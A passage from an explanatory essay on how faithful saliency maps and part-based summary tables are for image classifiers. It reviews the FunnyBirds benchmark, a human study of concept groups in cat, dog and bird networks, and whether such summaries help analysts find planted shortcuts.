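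Two other measures assess whether the explanation picks out all the important parts and no others, and whether it changes sensibly when one asks about a different species. Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of network and explanation method on all three measures.

BagNet, which evaluates small patches of the image separately and adds up the results, had the best average. A heatmap therefore describes almost exactly how it works. A version of LRP for vision transformers came second, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to try SATs on those networks. Among the methods that work with any network, Integrated Gradients did best on average. Grad-CAM and RISE tended to miss important parts, possibly because their maps are coarse and the parts are small. The ranking of the methods also varied between networks.

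All the methods were weak on correctness. They tended to find the right areas but did not reliably show which mattered more. This is the study's most relevant result for a SAT, which ranks parts. It suggests that the group of parts at the top of the table is more trustworthy than their order.

Hesse and colleagues offer another possible explanation, that a single score per part is too simple to describe the network. For example, separate scores can't show that a beak and a tail are interchangeable. Their own measure has the same limit because it removes one part at a time.

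The result also doesn't transfer directly to SATs. FunnyBirds sums the scores in a part, while a SAT ranks parts by their mean score. FunnyBirds also checks the order in each image rather than an average over many images. Random errors in single images could cancel in a table for a whole species. FunnyBirds would be good for testing this because it comes with exact masks. One could build a SAT for each species and compare it with the average effect of removing each part. Any disagreement would come from the maps or the averaging rather than from segmentation.

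How well a method does can also depend on the test. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) followed the 2020 design and built a network with a known shortcut, to see whether its faithfulness tests would help users choose a method. A smoothed and squared version of Integrated Gradients did better than the plain version in those tests, which made it the most promising choice for finding the shortcut.

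### Do people agree that it is an eye?

Even when a map is accurate, someone still has to say what it highlights. People were fairly consistent in saying what ACE's groups showed. In *Unsupervised discovery of Interpretable Visual Concepts*, Mazini Rodrigues, Boutry and Najman (2023) asked a similar question about cat and dog faces.

For each feature map in a network's last convolutional layer, the method records which patch of each picture produces the strongest response. It then groups the feature maps that respond in the same places. To show what a group represents, it covers large parts of a picture, then smaller ones, and measures how far the picture falls or rises in a ranking of all pictures by class score. The parts with the largest effect stay bright in the final image.

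Twenty-four people from Brazil and France took part, 11 of them computer experts. They looked at 12 groups from two networks, a ResNet-18 and a VGG16. Each group was illustrated by eight cats and eight dogs, and participants said which part of the animal was bright. For each group, one or two of the 13 possible parts received most of the votes. Eyes and muzzle were the most common answers, and experts and non-experts agreed. The paper describes this agreement in words and votes, without a statistic that corrects for chance.

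Agreement about a name doesn't mean the group represents a single thing. For one ResNet-18 group, people chose the eyes and muzzle for cats, but the eyes and ears for dogs. In a separate check, 12 people labelled individual pictures, ten per group. The most common label covered 30 to 70 per cent of the pictures in a group, and the labels included "eyes", "eyes' region" and "eyes and forehead". These labels overlap so much that a table with a row for each would split one region's influence between several names.

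The results for birds were less clear. Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues trained the same types of network to tell warblers from sparrows, using photographs with each body part's position marked. They assigned each bright region to the nearest marked part. On average, the two most common parts in a group together accounted for only about a fifth of the pictures, and in about a quarter the centre of the bright region lay outside the box around the bird. A cat's or dog's face may be easier to name because it has few parts, close together.

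The same 24 people compared the ResNet-18 with a biased version trained on only 50 dark cats and 50 beige dogs. For each of eight pairs of images, they chose the network that seemed to highlight only the parts important for telling cats from dogs. They picked the less biased network in 149 of 192 answers, or about 77 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The number who picked it ranged from 14 to all 24, depending on the pair.

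This is a better result than in either of Adebayo's user studies, but the task was easier. Participants could compare the biased network with a less biased one, which an analyst with a single classifier can't do. One network was also trained on almost 20,000 pictures and the other on 100, so participants may have recognised a poorly trained network without realising that fur colour was the problem.

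### Summaries as a source of hypotheses

A defender of part-based summaries can accept most of these results and argue that a summary only has to suggest what to test, since an edit then shows whether the classifier relies on it. Adebayo and colleagues described practice similarly in 2022, with someone inspecting attributions and forming a hypothesis about the network. The discovery of the source tag on the horses followed this pattern.

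The reply works well for false alarms. If a table ranks the eyes first only because of their contrast, covering them convincingly in a few hundred photographs will have little effect, and the analyst will have lost some time. The less selective the summary is, the more time the analyst loses. Suppose one in ten classifiers uses a tag, and a map highlights the tag in 90 per cent of those that do and 80 per cent of those that don't. A highlighted tag then raises the probability that the classifier uses it from 10 to only about 11 per cent, so the analyst would do about as well testing every visible tag without the maps.

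Editing features works less well for shortcuts that the summary misses, because nobody edits a feature they have no reason to suspect. However, testing with only clean pictures is harsher than most real audits. Someone who summarises the training photographs of a class will include the tagged ones, and if the whole class is tagged, every picture will show the tag. The summary can still miss a rare tag or blur. If eyes and ears top the table, it may even discourage a further search, because a sensible classifier would use those features.

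Neither of Adebayo's user studies tested this way of working, because participants had to judge the classifier from the explanations alone. A fairer experiment would let all participants edit the photographs and rerun the classifier, but give only half of them a summary of which parts the classifier relies on. If that half found the planted shortcut sooner, the summary would be useful even if it ranked the parts wrongly.
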